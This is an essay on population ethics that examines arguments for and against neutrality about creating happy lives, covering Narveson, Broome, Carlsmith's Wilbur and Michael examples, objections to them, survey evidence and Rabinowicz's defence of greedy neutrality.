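# Joe Carlsmith's case against neutrality about creating happy lives

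## The view that adding happy people is neither good nor bad

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. Suppose that a couple could have a child who would have a good life and that, unrealistically, nobody else would be better or worse off either way. One of the field's basic questions is whether the fact that the child's life would be good counts in favour of having the child.

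Many people think that adding happy people is neither good nor bad, and a number of philosophers have tried to show that they are right. Joe Carlsmith (2021) disagrees, and argues in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule* (also titled *Against neutrality about creating happy lives*) that creating someone with a wonderful life does something good for that person.

The *neutrality intuition* is the view that the happiness a new person would have is no reason to create them or, in another version, that adding them makes the world neither better nor worse. Hardly anyone is neutral about lives full of suffering, so people usually hold this intuition as part of the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones merely because they would be happy. Many who hold it also hold a *person-affecting view*, on which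 an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. The main rival is the *total view*, on which one population is better than another if it contains more total *wellbeing*. Wellbeing is how well a life goes, as a whole, for the person who lives it, so on the total view the wellbeing of the couple's child counts.

### Narveson's argument of 1967

Much of the modern debate goes back to *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, a 1967 paper by the philosopher Jan Narveson. Narveson was defending utilitarianism, the theory that we should judge acts by their effects on happiness, against the common objection that the theory would require us to have as many children as possible, so long as their happiness exceeded their misery.

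Narveson starts by separating a child's own happiness, which he calls the direct effect of having the child, from the child's effects on everyone else. If a couple knew that their son would bring peace to the world, they would have a good reason to have him, but that reason would be what he did for other people. The objection to utilitarianism works only if the child's own happiness is a reason to have the child.

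Narveson restates the utilitarian principle "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" as "everyone should be as happy as possible", so it does not tell us to aim at both the greatest happiness and the greatest number. The restated principle is a conditional: for any x, if x is a person who exists, then x should be as happy as possible. It covers whatever people there are and leaves open how many there should be. Narveson adds that for a utilitarian every duty arises on somebody's account, so we must always be able to say whose happiness is at stake.

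A utilitarian might reply that a happy child raises the general happiness. If the average happiness in a population is 1, adding a child whose happiness is 2 raises the average; in a population of nine, it rises to 1.1. Narveson thinks it is a fallacy to infer from this that a couple has a moral reason to have the child. He imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that something is about to make the Fervians much happier on average. A city of extremely happy Martians then becomes part of Fervia. This raises the average, but no Fervian who heard the announcement is any happier. The king used "Fervians" to mean one group when he made the promise and a larger group when he claimed to have kept it.

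According to Narveson, we must ask whether the child is *happier as a result of being born*, which is a different question from whether the child is happy. Being happier requires a comparison, but the child was not less happy before birth, and there is no unborn version of the child to compare with. So the child's happiness has not increased. Nobody else's has directly increased either, so Narveson concludes that there is no moral reason to have the child.

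The argument depends heavily on the premise that a moral reason must involve a change in some particular person's happiness. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian whom Narveson quotes, did not accept this premise, and preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy beings. Narveson answers that this is a preference about population size and so a matter of taste. He argues that duties arise once there are people to owe them to, and that nobody thinks we must try to create more duties. For example, the duty to keep our promises does not require us to make as many promises as we can.

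The comparison with promises is weaker than it looks. In *Problems of Population Theory*, Jeff McMahan (1981) discussed a similar analogy by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. He pointed out that it fails if we grant that extra happy people have value, because we then have a reason to create people that has no counterpart in the case of promises. Smart does grant this. Narveson followed his view to its conclusion and ended his paper by asking whether a universe with people in it is morally better than one without. He thought that, on utilitarian grounds, it is not better as such.

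### Why a miserable child is different

Narveson also held that a couple have a duty not to have a child if they can foresee that the child would be miserable. He admitted that this looks peculiar, because if being born cannot make anyone happier, it cannot make anyone unhappier either.

His solution depends on how a duty can be broken. A general duty has the form "for every x, if x is F, then we should do G for x". We comply with it if we do G for everyone who is F, or if nobody is F. We break it only if some actual person is F and we don't do G for them. Suppose we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible. If Jones has no son, there is no son he is failing to make happy, so he doesn't break the duty by staying childless. But if the Smiths have a child with a painful hereditary disease, they do break it, because there is now an actual person whose suffering they could have prevented.

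This argument proves more than most people would want. Narveson pointed out that if we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, we would break it by having any child we knew would be less happy than that. He asked how many children there are for whom we could not foresee this, and took the problem as a reason to doubt that utilitarians have such a duty.

McMahan, who named the pairing "the Asymmetry", raised a different objection in a review of a later essay by Narveson. If coming into existence cannot be better or worse for a person, then it is not worse for the miserable child, and only the half of the asymmetry about happy children follows. McMahan argued that to get both halves, Narveson needs the principle that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some actual person, a "complainant". A miserable child would exist to complain, whereas a happy child the couple never have would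 not. But the principle gives this result only if being created can be bad for someone, which Narveson denied.

Narveson gives a partial answer in the 1967 paper. He concedes that parents do not inflict pain on a child merely by giving birth, and he rests the case mainly on a duty to reduce existing suffering, which does not require that anyone be worse off than they would otherwise have been. But a couple who avoid having a miserable child prevent a sufferer from existing rather than reduce anyone's suffering. The duty covers their case only if it includes preventing misery by not creating the person who would undergo it, and someone who accepts that may reasonably wonder why nothing similar applies to happiness.

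Narveson's *Moral problems of population* (1973) states the position in the sentence people now usually quote: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Theron Pummer quotes it and rejects it in *Adding happy people*. Pummer imagines a button that would create billions of happy people on lush, empty planets, at no cost and with no harm to anyone, and believes that it would be wrong not to press it. The reasoning in Narveson's 1967 paper implies that whether to press it is a matter of taste.

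### Person-affecting views

The Oxford philosopher John Broome, in his half of Broome and Morton's *The Value of a Person* (1994), finds two arguments in Narveson's paper. The first, about value, is that a state of affairs is better than another only if it is better for someone, and existing is not better for a person than not existing, so creating a person does not in itself make things better. The second, about duty, is that we owe our duties to individuals, and we cannot owe anyone a duty to create them, since if we did not create them there would be nobody we had failed.

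The argument about value has two premises. One is the person-affecting view, which holds that one outcome is better than another only if it is better *for someone*. The other is that existing is never better for a person than never existing. Philosophers who reject this second premise hold *comparativism*, the view that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. A comparativist can accept the person-affecting view and still think that the couple improve the world by having a happy child, because they think existing is better for the child. So the person-affecting view alone does not imply neutrality.

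Derek Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, set out two "narrow" principles: an outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one, and an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. He tested them on a case in which we all choose to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves us unable to have children, and human history ends when we die. The absence of later people is worse for no one, so the principles imply that this outcome is not worse and that we did nothing wrong. Parfit thought both principles deeply mistaken, though not obviously so, because it is natural to doubt that anything could be bad if it is bad for no one.

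### Narveson fifty years later

In *Population and Having Children Now* (2017), Narveson, who had long since given up utilitarianism, returned to the question of whether the fact that a child would be happy is a good reason to have the child. He answered "of course!" and suggested that readers might have misunderstood his earlier papers on the point. He wrote that the existence of people leading good lives is normally a good thing, and so is a reason, as far as it goes, to bring such people into existence.

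He still held that creating people does not benefit them. Parents do not give life to anybody, he thought, because before the child exists there is no one to receive it. On his view, being better off means being better off at one time than at another, and if the person did not exist at the earlier time, "we have lost our comparator".

Narveson, the writer most closely associated with neutrality, came to deny it, at least as a claim about reasons, while keeping the argument about the missing comparison that had led him to it. He evidently no longer thought that a good must benefit someone in order to count. But he may have conceded less than the exclamation mark suggests. When he asks why the goodness of other people's lives should matter to us, he answers that parents and benevolent people simply like there to be happy people, and that additional people are generally useful to those around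 them. The first answer is close to what he had called taste, and the second is what he had called an indirect effect in 1967. He also insists that nobody may compel people to have children, or stop them, on the basis of how happy the children would be.

Narveson also changed his view of miserable children. He now comes down "on the No side" of whether the prospect of a bad life can rule out having a child, again because there is nobody yet to be harmed, although he treats a baby with a horrible and soon fatal disease as a different case. He thinks parents who leave others to support a very needy child may act wrongly, but because of the burden on those others. This is more consistent with the missing comparison than the 1967 paper was. It is also harder to believe, since most people would say that creating a child who will suffer terribly is wrong mainly because of the child's own suffering.

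### Broome's neutral range

Philosophers now mostly discuss neutrality in the form Broome gave it. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome defines it by comparing two worlds that are the same in every respect, including the wellbeing of everyone who exists in both, except that one contains an extra person. What Broome calls the intuition of neutrality is the view that the world with the extra person is neither better nor worse than the world without.

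The intuition covers only some lives. We think it bad to add someone whose life would be full of suffering, and some people think it good to add someone whose life would be extremely good. Between these extremes, there is supposed to be a *neutral range* of wellbeing, within which adding a person is neither better nor worse than not adding them. Broome allows that the range may have no upper limit, in which case it would include even the most wonderful life. The procreation asymmetry appears at the lower limit, because adding a person below it makes the world worse.

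Broome argues that scarcity cannot explain why we value prolonging lives but not starting them. Scarcity is an obvious explanation for the intuition, since each new person leaves fewer resources for everyone else, and perhaps that loss outweighs the good in the new person's life. But people who are already alive use resources too. If the demands of a new person outweighed the good of their life, then on average the same would be true of an existing person's next year of life, and we ought to be glad when people die. Instead, we spend a great deal on keeping one another alive. Broome's own explanation is that we care about the people who exist and want their lives to go better, but have no natural interest in there being more of them.

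Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this "our commonest intuition" and says he shares it, though he argues that we have to give it up. Much of his evidence comes from practice. When a government makes roads safer, the people it saves go on to have children and grandchildren, whose combined wellbeing will usually be far greater than that of the people saved. This is predictable, but Broome knew of no economist who had included those descendants in valuing road safety. He thinks only the intuition of neutrality can explain the omission.

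That seems too quick, since an economist might leave descendants out by convention, or because nobody agrees on how to value them. And when psychologists have asked people directly, the answers have not supported Broome. *Population ethical intuitions* (Lucius Caviola and colleagues, 2022) found that participants judged it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. The economist Dean Spears ran questionnaire experiments on the asymmetry itself and found few respondents who supported it. People may approve of extra happy lives on a questionnaire and still ignore them when they think about roads or hospitals, so Broome could be right about how we usually deliberate. But it would be a mistake to treat neutrality as a view that only a few philosophers reject.

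### Reasons to act and the value of the world

Carlsmith and Broome state the intuition differently. Carlsmith words it as a claim about reasons: the fact that someone would have a wonderful life is not itself a reason to create them. Broome's 1994 paper uses similar language at first. It describes a couple who have no children because they decide they would be slightly better off without them, although their child would have had a good life. Few people would think the couple acted wrongly, and Broome's explanation is that we see no reason to have the child, not even one that the couple's own interests outweigh. But later in the same paper Broome tries to restate the intuition in terms of the goodness of states of affairs, and his subsequent papers define neutrality in those terms from the start.

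Someone could accept one version and reject the other. They might think that the world would be better with the child in it, but that the couple have no responsibility to make it better in that way. Broome grants that the common intuition may have been about responsibility all along, and that his arguments may not refute it in this form because they are about goodness.

Carlsmith claims that there is a reason to create a person who would have a wonderful life. He deliberately doesn't claim that anyone is obliged to do so, or that not doing so wrongs the person. He could therefore agree that Broome's couple did nothing wrong by not having a child, but he would say that the good life their child would have had gave them some reason to have one.

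## Carlsmith's case that creating a happy life does something good for that person

Carlsmith published the essay in March 2021 on his blog, Hands and Cities, and it appears on his website under the later title about the golden rule. He left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 and was due to start at the AI company Anthropic in mid-November. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he would help design the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The constitution describes the character the company wants Claude to have.

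In *Against neutrality about creating happy lives*, Carlsmith begins with what his own life means to him, rather than with a principle about value or duty, as Narveson and Broome do. He then asks how he would feel towards someone who had deliberately given him that life, and imagines choosing whether to give a stranger such a life.

### What a life can mean to the person living it

Carlsmith lists things from his life, including friends, dogs, dances, and a curb where he used to sit with his friends after school. The chance to have been alive among such things seems to him "incredibly precious", and he thinks his mind would turn to it if he learned that he was about to die. The word "good" seems too weak to him, because he feels something closer to loyalty or awe than to a judgment that life has been worth it. He sometimes meets people whose views imply that he would be better off dead. He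 can usually sympathize somewhat with odd philosophical positions, but he rejects this one outright, as he would reject the claim that he is the only conscious being.

All of this assumes that some lives are very good for the people living them, and that those people can know it. Someone who is neutral about creating people can agree. Narveson was in favour of making people happy, and Broome's neutral range may include wonderful lives. So far Carlsmith's argument counts against pessimism but not against neutrality, because someone can think a life is well worth continuing without thinking there was a reason to start it.

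Carlsmith wonders whether people who don't want their lives to end, but aren't enthusiastic about them either, are more drawn to neutrality. He admits that he has little evidence for this.

### Wilbur and Michael

It is hard to be grateful to a machine that picked you at random. Parents are also an awkward case for gratitude, since most of them wanted a child rather than the particular child they got. Carlsmith compares them to an eccentric philanthropist who gives a million dollars to a random person.

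To get round this, he imagines a man called Wilbur with a machine that can create one particular person, Carlsmith, and can show Wilbur that person's whole life in advance. Wilbur can spend a few unpleasant hours adjusting instruments and filling in forms to use the machine, or he can take a lovely walk to a café, in which case Carlsmith will never exist. Wilbur looks through the life, including its pains and disappointments, then gives up the walk and creates Carlsmith. Carlsmith says he would thank Wilbur as he would someone who had saved his life, and would pay him if Wilbur accepted money.

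Carlsmith then imagines being at the machine himself, able to create Michael, who would have a wonderful life of about eighty years. He pictures Michael as a child lying face down in wet grass, and later crossing a city to meet a woman he loves. He also pictures betrayal, months of regret, and finally Michael as an old man dying of cancer, weeping with gratitude for everything he has had. Michael's life would mean to him what Carlsmith's own life means to Carlsmith. Carlsmith would want others to give him a chance to live, so by the golden rule he should do the same for them in suitably similar circumstances.

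If someone is grateful to Wilbur for creating him, that suggests Wilbur had a reason to do so, because we are grateful to people for doing something *for us*. A swimmer thanks her rescuer for her life, which is also what gave him a reason to jump in, and it is natural to think that Wilbur's case works in the same way. Being glad is weaker evidence than being grateful. Someone can be glad that their grandparents happened to catch the same train, and this is no evidence that anybody had a reason to put them on it.

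But nobody misses out if Wilbur goes to the café, whereas a rescuer who walks on leaves someone to drown. A defender of neutrality can therefore grant that Carlsmith should be grateful, now that he exists, and still deny that Wilbur had any reason beforehand to create him. To rule this out, Carlsmith needs the further premise that the good a person would have if created counts in favour of creating them, even though nobody goes without it if they are never created. That premise is very close to the point in dispute. The story of Wilbur makes it attractive, probably more so than an abstract statement could, but isn't an independent argument for it.

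The golden rule has a similar gap. We usually apply it by imagining ourselves in the other person's position. Carlsmith can imagine being Michael, alive and grateful, but an uncreated Michael has no position to imagine. The rule is therefore much more help in seeing what creating Michael would do for him than in seeing what is lost if Carlsmith goes for his walk instead.

This fits his cautious conclusion that he has a reason to create Michael but may not owe it to him. But that conclusion is in some tension with his comparison of Wilbur to someone who saves a life, since most people think you must save a life if you would miss only a walk by doing so. If it may not be wrong to take the walk instead of creating Michael, the two cases must differ somehow. The obvious candidate is that Michael would not exist to suffer the loss, as defenders of neutrality have long argued.

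Carlsmith mainly wants to deny that neutrality is *directly* intuitive, so that philosophers will stop treating it as something a theory of population ethics has to accommodate. He grants that intuitions about particular cases aren't the only evidence, and cites abstract arguments against neutrality that he finds extremely strong. He also concedes that neutrality gets some support from our feeling a stronger pull to help existing people than to create new ones. But he thinks this shows only a difference in strength, which people who reject neutrality can accept.

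### Whether existing can be good for someone

Carlsmith wants to do something good for Michael, and compares creating him to inviting him to the greatest party there has ever been. A supporter of the total view would say that Michael's happiness adds to the sum of wellbeing, but Carlsmith doesn't want to put it like that, and says he isn't treating Michael as a "container" for extra goodness. This leaves him open to an objection that the total view avoids.

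Drawing on work by Ralf Bader, the philosopher Michael Plant argued in the online discussion of the essay that "better for" is a relation between two lives. He thinks that saying a world with Joe in it is better for Joe than a world without him is incomplete, like saying "Joe is to the left of" without saying what he is to the left of. A life is good or bad for someone because of other facts about it, such as how happy the person is, and a life that never happens has no such facts. It doesn't even have zero happiness, just as a person without a bank account doesn't have a balance of zero. Plant concludes that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, nor equally good.

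This objection is related to Narveson's point that a person's condition before birth can't be compared with their condition after it, but it is more careful. Carlsmith offers two replies. The first, which he takes from McMahan, is that being created can be *good* for someone without being *better* for them. Michael's joys would be good for Michael whether or not there is another life to compare them with. The second is comparativism, the view that existing can be better for someone than never existing. Carlsmith leans towards this view, partly because it seems true that Joe would prefer to live even if Joe never exists, and he thinks treating people well mostly means responding to what they care about or would care about. But he doesn't rely much on either reply. He is more confident that it makes sense to be glad to be alive, and grateful to whoever caused it, than he is in any premise about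 what "better for" requires.

Plant called the idea that something can be "good for" a person without being "better for" them a linguistic sleight of hand. He is glad to be alive too, but he can still ask whether he is justified in being glad, and he thinks this question leads back to the argument about comparison. He also questions the appeal to what Joe would prefer, because a person who doesn't exist has no preferences, and he finds it unclear what sort of being we are consulting when we ask.

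Part of the disagreement is about the form of the "better for" relation. Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert have defended comparativism by treating "better for" as a relation among three things: two outcomes and a person. On that reading, none of the three is missing when Carlsmith compares the actual world with one that lacks him, because he exists. Plant said he didn't see why anyone would want to set the relation up that way.

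Plant is right that gladness proves nothing by itself about value. But his own position, like Narveson's, has an implication that is hard to accept, which is that being created isn't worse even for a child who will only suffer. Plant said he was inclined to accept this, but most people won't be. They will want to say that such a life is bad for the child, even though there is no other life to compare it with, and this is McMahan's idea applied to badness. If they use the idea there, they can't dismiss it as a trick when Carlsmith applies it to Michael's happiness. They could still deny that the good gives anyone a reason to act, but they would need another argument for that.

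Plant has no objection to saying that a world containing Joe is *impersonally* better. Carlsmith could keep his reason to create Michael on that basis, but he could no longer say that he was doing it for Michael.

### Michael's worst moments

A commenter writing as antimonyanthony made a different objection. The commenter found the essay moving, had known joys of the kind Carlsmith describes, and would want new people to share them if there were no costs. Opponents of creating happy lives are therefore not all lukewarm about being alive. But for this commenter, Michael's regret and his cancer outweighed all the rest. The commenter thought it would be cruel to create those moments except to prevent greater pain, and that not creating Michael would not be cruel at all.

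On this view, Michael's happy moments can't outweigh his miserable ones, however many there are. The commenter compares this to refusing to torture a person in exchange for any number of beautiful, lifeless planets that nobody will ever see. Someone can refuse that trade while understanding how large the number is. The golden rule also gives a different result. The commenter would not want anyone to impose terrible suffering on them on the grounds that the good things in life made it worthwhile, and that includes a past self who had forgotten how bad the worst moments are. This view belongs to a wider family that gives priority to preventing suffering, which philosophers call *suffering-focused ethics*. In its purest versions, joy and friendship matter only so far as they help to reduce suffering.

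Carlsmith makes his claim with other things equal, which answers only part of the objection. This condition sets aside any harm Michael would do to other people, which the commenter also had in mind, but not the cancer, which is part of the life Carlsmith is asking about. On the cancer, Carlsmith has to rely on Michael's own verdict on his life as a whole. The commenter would presumably answer that the grateful man on his deathbed can't speak for the man who was begging for relief.

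We do let people speak for themselves in this way once they exist. Patients go through painful operations for the sake of the years that follow, and nobody thinks they wrong their suffering selves. If no amount of happiness could make up for terrible moments, it would also be hard to explain why a painless death wouldn't be a favour to almost everyone, apart from its effects on others. The commenter wasn't certain of the view and admitted that it has counterintuitive implications. But unlike the patients, Michael can't consent in advance. Someone who thinks consent makes the difference could reject the commenter's claim about votes and still hesitate to use the machine.

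Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, describes a position between the two, which he finds in Johann Frick's work. On this view, the good things in a life might weaken the reasons against creating it without being reasons in favour. Aaron compares these good things to a shock absorber. If this is right, Michael's happiness could make it permissible to create him despite the cancer, without giving anyone a reason to do so. The view would also answer Carlsmith's complaint that creating anyone is "all downside" if you count the bad parts of new lives and ignore the good parts.

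Taking "other things equal" seriously may also weaken the appeal of Carlsmith's example, because much of what is attractive about Michael's life involves other people, such as the woman he loves and the children around his bed. Another commenter suggested that our feelings about new lives depend heavily on how those lives affect other people, and said that adding happy people who never affect anyone feels very different. Readers who feel strongly that Michael should exist may feel that way partly for his family's sake.

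### How many people are neutral

Plant remarked that whether someone has the neutrality intuition is simply a psychological fact about them. Caviola and colleagues tested for it in two experiments with American participants recruited online. They described a happiness scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neither good nor bad) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable). They then asked people to imagine a world and rate how much better or worse its overall value would be with one more person in it. In one experiment, 157 people rated additions to a world of a million people at level 0. In the other, 369 people started from either an empty world or one with ten billion people at level 0, and each rated either a happy or an unhappy addition before rating a neutral one. The table gives the average ratings, where 1 means "much worse", 4 "equally good" and 7 "much better".

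| World before the addition | Person at +100 | Person at 0 | Person at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million people | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| Nobody | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion people | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

On average, people thought that adding a happy person made the world better by about as much as adding an unhappy person made it worse, so they did not show the procreation asymmetry.

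The ratings were furthest from the midpoint in the empty world, where there is nobody else for the new person to affect. This is the best reply to the worry that respondents were counting effects on other people, such as the company a blissful neighbour provides or the care a miserable one may need. A preference for somebody existing over nobody existing can't explain much of the result, because respondents rated a neutral person in the empty world at only 4.25.

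The same researchers found that people think happiness can make up for suffering within a life, but only if there is more happiness than suffering. In an experiment with 474 participants, one group considered lives that alternated between feelings like falling in love and feelings like being tortured. On average, they said such lives had to be happy about 75% of the time for it to be better that they exist. A later experiment used mild feelings and told participants that the good and bad ones were equally intense. The average fell to about 60%, and the most common answer was 51%. So most respondents would probably agree with Carlsmith, rather than the commenter, about Michael, whose life is mostly good. But they may be more hesitant to create such lives themselves, because people in preliminary studies wanted a higher proportion of happiness when asked whether they would push a button to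 create a population.

Their preference for extra happy people also had limits. In another experiment, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Some participants mentioned overcrowding, even though the researchers had told them that overpopulation would not be a problem.

Carlsmith's claim is about reasons, whereas Caviola and colleagues asked about the value of the world. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, asked more directly about reasons. He described a happy couple with two children who were undecided about having a third. He then asked whether various facts, if the couple somehow knew them, should each count as an ethical reason for having the child, a reason against, or neither. One fact was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and another was that the child's life would be full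 of suffering. In two surveys, of 232 and 186 people, nearly three-quarters thought that the good life counted in favour and the bad life against. Only 12.5% and 15.1% gave the answers that match the asymmetry.

Spears's later surveys are less favourable to Carlsmith. Each respondent saw a single quality of life, from 0 for the worst possible to 10 for the best, and said whether it counted for or against having the child. Aaron points out that even at 10, no more than about 47% said it counted in favour. Two changes might explain the drop. Respondents no longer saw a good life and a bad one side by side, and the "irrelevant" option now included a note that the child's quality of life might still matter to the couple for non-moral reasons. That note may have made people more comfortable saying that a happy child is a fine thing to want but that there is no moral reason to have one.

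Aaron also argues that the high figures in the first surveys may be misleading. The couple were hesitating, perhaps because they feared the child would be ill or would take attention away from the other two. News that the child will be very happy removes some of those fears, and a respondent who noticed this could only tick "reason in favour". In one survey, Spears told half the respondents that everyone except the new child would be equally well off either way, and this made no difference to the answers. Aaron replies that respondents might still have assumed the parents didn't know this.

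Spears also found that people were more likely to give asymmetric answers if they saw the good life before the bad one, mainly among those who did badly on a short test of whether people stop to check their first answer. He thinks some people find the asymmetry intuitive at first and drop it when they reflect. If so, neutrality has some of the direct appeal that Carlsmith says it lacks, at least for a minority, but reflection counts against it.

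David Reinstein, who summarised two evaluations of the Caviola paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, searched for follow-up studies and found none. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, had only "weak confidence" that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because he expects their answers to depend on which options they are given. The other, an anonymous economist, objected that an average of many different moral views may not be a view that anyone holds. The average of 4.74 in the table, for example, could include many people who chose the neutral midpoint.

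McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, still writes that most people, or at least most secular people in the West, accept the asymmetry. The surveys make that doubtful for Americans judging which world is better, but it is quite possible for people judging what a couple has moral reason to do. None of these experiments used Carlsmith's own cases. A reviewer of *Against neutrality about creating happy lives* on the forum LessWrong suggested testing whether everyone responds to Wilbur and Michael as Carlsmith does. The reviewer found the essay convincing, but expected to change sides again after reading the next piece on population ethics.

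## Whether neutrality can be held consistently

Readers unmoved by the examples of Wilbur and Michael may still have to give up neutrality, because it conflicts with other beliefs that almost everyone holds. In *Against neutrality about creating happy lives*, Carlsmith only sketches the abstract arguments and refers readers to Broome and to a thesis by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. The arguments rely on two ordinary beliefs: that if we create someone, a better life for them is better than a worse one, and that creating someone who will be miserable is bad.

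### At most one neutral level

"Neutral" most naturally means that the world with the extra person is exactly as good as the world without them. Hilary Greaves, quoted by a commenter on the essay, explains why this can't be right. Suppose we could add a person at wellbeing level 5, or add the same person at level 100. If each addition is exactly as good as adding nobody, then the two additions are exactly as good as each other, because "exactly as good as" is transitive. But adding the person at level 100 is plainly better, because it is better for them and everyone else is equally well off either way.

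This leaves room for one neutral level, but not for two. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, argued that there must be exactly one if, for any two worlds, either one is better or they are equally good. Adding someone with a terrible life makes the world worse, and adding someone with a superb life presumably makes it better. Somewhere in between, the verdict changes, and Broome took this to be a level at which adding the person is exactly as good as not adding them. (Strictly, this also assumes that value doesn't jump at the point where the verdict changes.)

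Defenders of neutrality can avoid the problem by saying only that the world with the extra person is neither better nor worse. Philosophers call two things *incommensurate* if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Broome's example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to fight for France. "Neither better nor worse" isn't transitive, so adding a person at 5 and adding one at 100 can each be neither better nor worse than adding no one, even though 100 is better than 5. In 1996 Broome thought a theory of this kind offered the best hope for progress.

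### Greedy neutrality

He later decided that it fails too. His argument compares three worlds. The numbers are levels of lifetime wellbeing, Ω means the person doesn't exist, and levels 1 and 4 are both in the neutral range.

| World | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Ω |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B is A with a neutral life added, so B is neither better nor worse than A. C is better than B, because it has more total wellbeing (8 rather than 7) and shares it equally. If C were worse than A, then B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. But B isn't worse than A, so C can't be worse than A.

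This is odd, because C seems worse than A in one way and better in none. In Broome's example, the first person lives for eighty years in A but only sixty in C. Losing twenty years is bad, and the only other change is the addition of a neutral life. Something bad plus something neutral ought to be bad overall. Broome calls this kind of neutrality *greedy*, because the new life cancels the harm to the existing person. In other examples, a neutral life cancels a benefit.

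Broome thinks greediness also defeats the purpose of believing in neutrality, which was to let us ignore changes in population. Climate change will kill a great many people and change how many are ever born. Broome expects the second effect to be large, since a few extra people now mean more people in every later generation. If this change in population can cancel the badness of the deaths, climate change is probably neither good nor bad. He finds this absurd and concludes that there is at most one neutral level of wellbeing, so that adding a person above it makes the world better and adding one below it makes the world worse.

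He still thinks neutrality may be tenable as a view about our responsibilities, in which case we might be entitled to ignore climate change's effect on the size of the population. That would help a good deal in practice, but it does little to answer Carlsmith, who claims only that he has *a reason* to create Michael. If the world would be better with Michael in it, that seems to be at least some reason to create him.

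### The argument from risk

No parent can be certain that a child will have a good life. Suppose that a child has a 99% chance of a life with wellbeing of +50 and a 1% chance of a life with wellbeing of −50. If we count both possibilities, the expected value is 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 50 = 49. But under the procreation asymmetry, only the miserable life counts, so the expected value is −0.5. Improving the odds brings this closer to zero but never above it. Almost every birth therefore looks bad as far as the child's own wellbeing goes.

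Beckstead (2013) sets out this argument in chapter 4 of his thesis. It relies on the principle that an act that could turn out badly but couldn't turn out well is bad in expectation. The parents' happiness could easily outweigh a loss as small as 0.5, so a believer in the asymmetry needn't oppose having children. But parents would then have to admit that the child's welfare counted against having the child and that they went ahead for their own sake, which Beckstead finds disturbing.

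He also describes a mother whose own happiness doesn't affect the choice. She can give her child a 99.99% chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01% chance of a life not worth living, or she can guarantee the child a neutral life. Someone who counts only the misery must tell her to choose the neutral life.

One reply is to judge the child's prospects as a whole, so that creating someone is neutral if their prospects are good and bad if their prospects are bad. Beckstead calls this the "Tricky Expectation View". It has sensible implications for the mother's choice, but it conflicts with his principle, because it implies that some acts are neutral even though they could turn out badly and couldn't turn out well. He adds that we can change the case so that a different child would exist in each possible outcome. No single child then has good prospects, but the first option still seems better.

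Another reply is to give the happiness of new people only partial weight. If it counts for 5% as much as other wellbeing, a 95% chance of a life at +100 and a 5% chance of one at −100 comes to 0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25, which is still worse than a neutral life. A higher weight solves this but makes the view less attractive to people drawn to neutrality. Beckstead imagines a philanthropist who can either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they wouldn't otherwise have had. Most people would say the philanthropist should help the blind, and Beckstead admits that this is hard to explain if new people count fully.

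The argument from risk assumes that happy lives can never cancel anything bad, while the greediness argument assumes that they can. In his 1996 paper, Broome considered adding two people together, one at level 3 and one at −1. If the happy person counts for nothing, adding the pair makes the world worse. But if adding the happy person is incommensurate with adding no one, and the neutral range runs from zero upwards without limit, adding the pair makes the world neither better nor worse, because the happy life cancels the miserable one. The same is true of the gamble with an expected value of 49. Greedy neutrality therefore avoids the argument from risk and its verdict of −0.5, but it leads to Broome's worlds A and C.

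### Accepting greediness

Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, thinks that we should accept greediness. He argues that Broome uses "neutral" in two senses. If a neutral change leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, then combining it with a bad change should make things worse overall. But Broome first defined the neutrality intuition only as the claim that adding the person makes the world neither better nor worse, which doesn't rule out the addition cancelling out a bad change.

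Rabinowicz also explains why additions might be incommensurate, a claim Broome had called a "fudge" if left unexplained. On his account, one world is better than another if we are *required* to prefer it. If we may prefer either, the two are *on a par*, a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 5, and each of us may choose any level in it as a standard. We then score a world by subtracting that level from each person's wellbeing and adding up the results. If we choose level 1, world A scores 5 and world C scores 6, so we prefer C. If we choose level 4, A scores 2 and C scores 0, so we prefer A. Both preferences are permissible, so A and C are on a par.

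Broome objected that opposite preferences are fine in matters of taste but implausible when the question is how morally good the world is. The objection has some force, especially since Narveson had called a preference for more people a matter of taste to keep it out of morality.

But Broome's own theory has much the same trouble with large changes. He thinks there is one neutral level, but that its location is vague. Rabinowicz compares a world of two people, at levels 30 and 40, with a world where those two fall to level 3 and a hundred more people exist at the same level. If the neutral level is 1, the larger world is better, with a total of 204 above neutral against 68. If it is 3, the smaller world is better, with 64 against 0. If both levels fall within the vague region, Broome has to say that it is indeterminate which world is better. He can hardly call it absurd, then, that Rabinowicz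 ranks neither above the other.

I think that is a good reply to the charge of absurdity, but it doesn't give people what they wanted from neutrality. Rabinowicz admits that incommensurateness tends to spread, which makes many large events neither good nor bad overall. He also leaves open how we should choose between incommensurate options.

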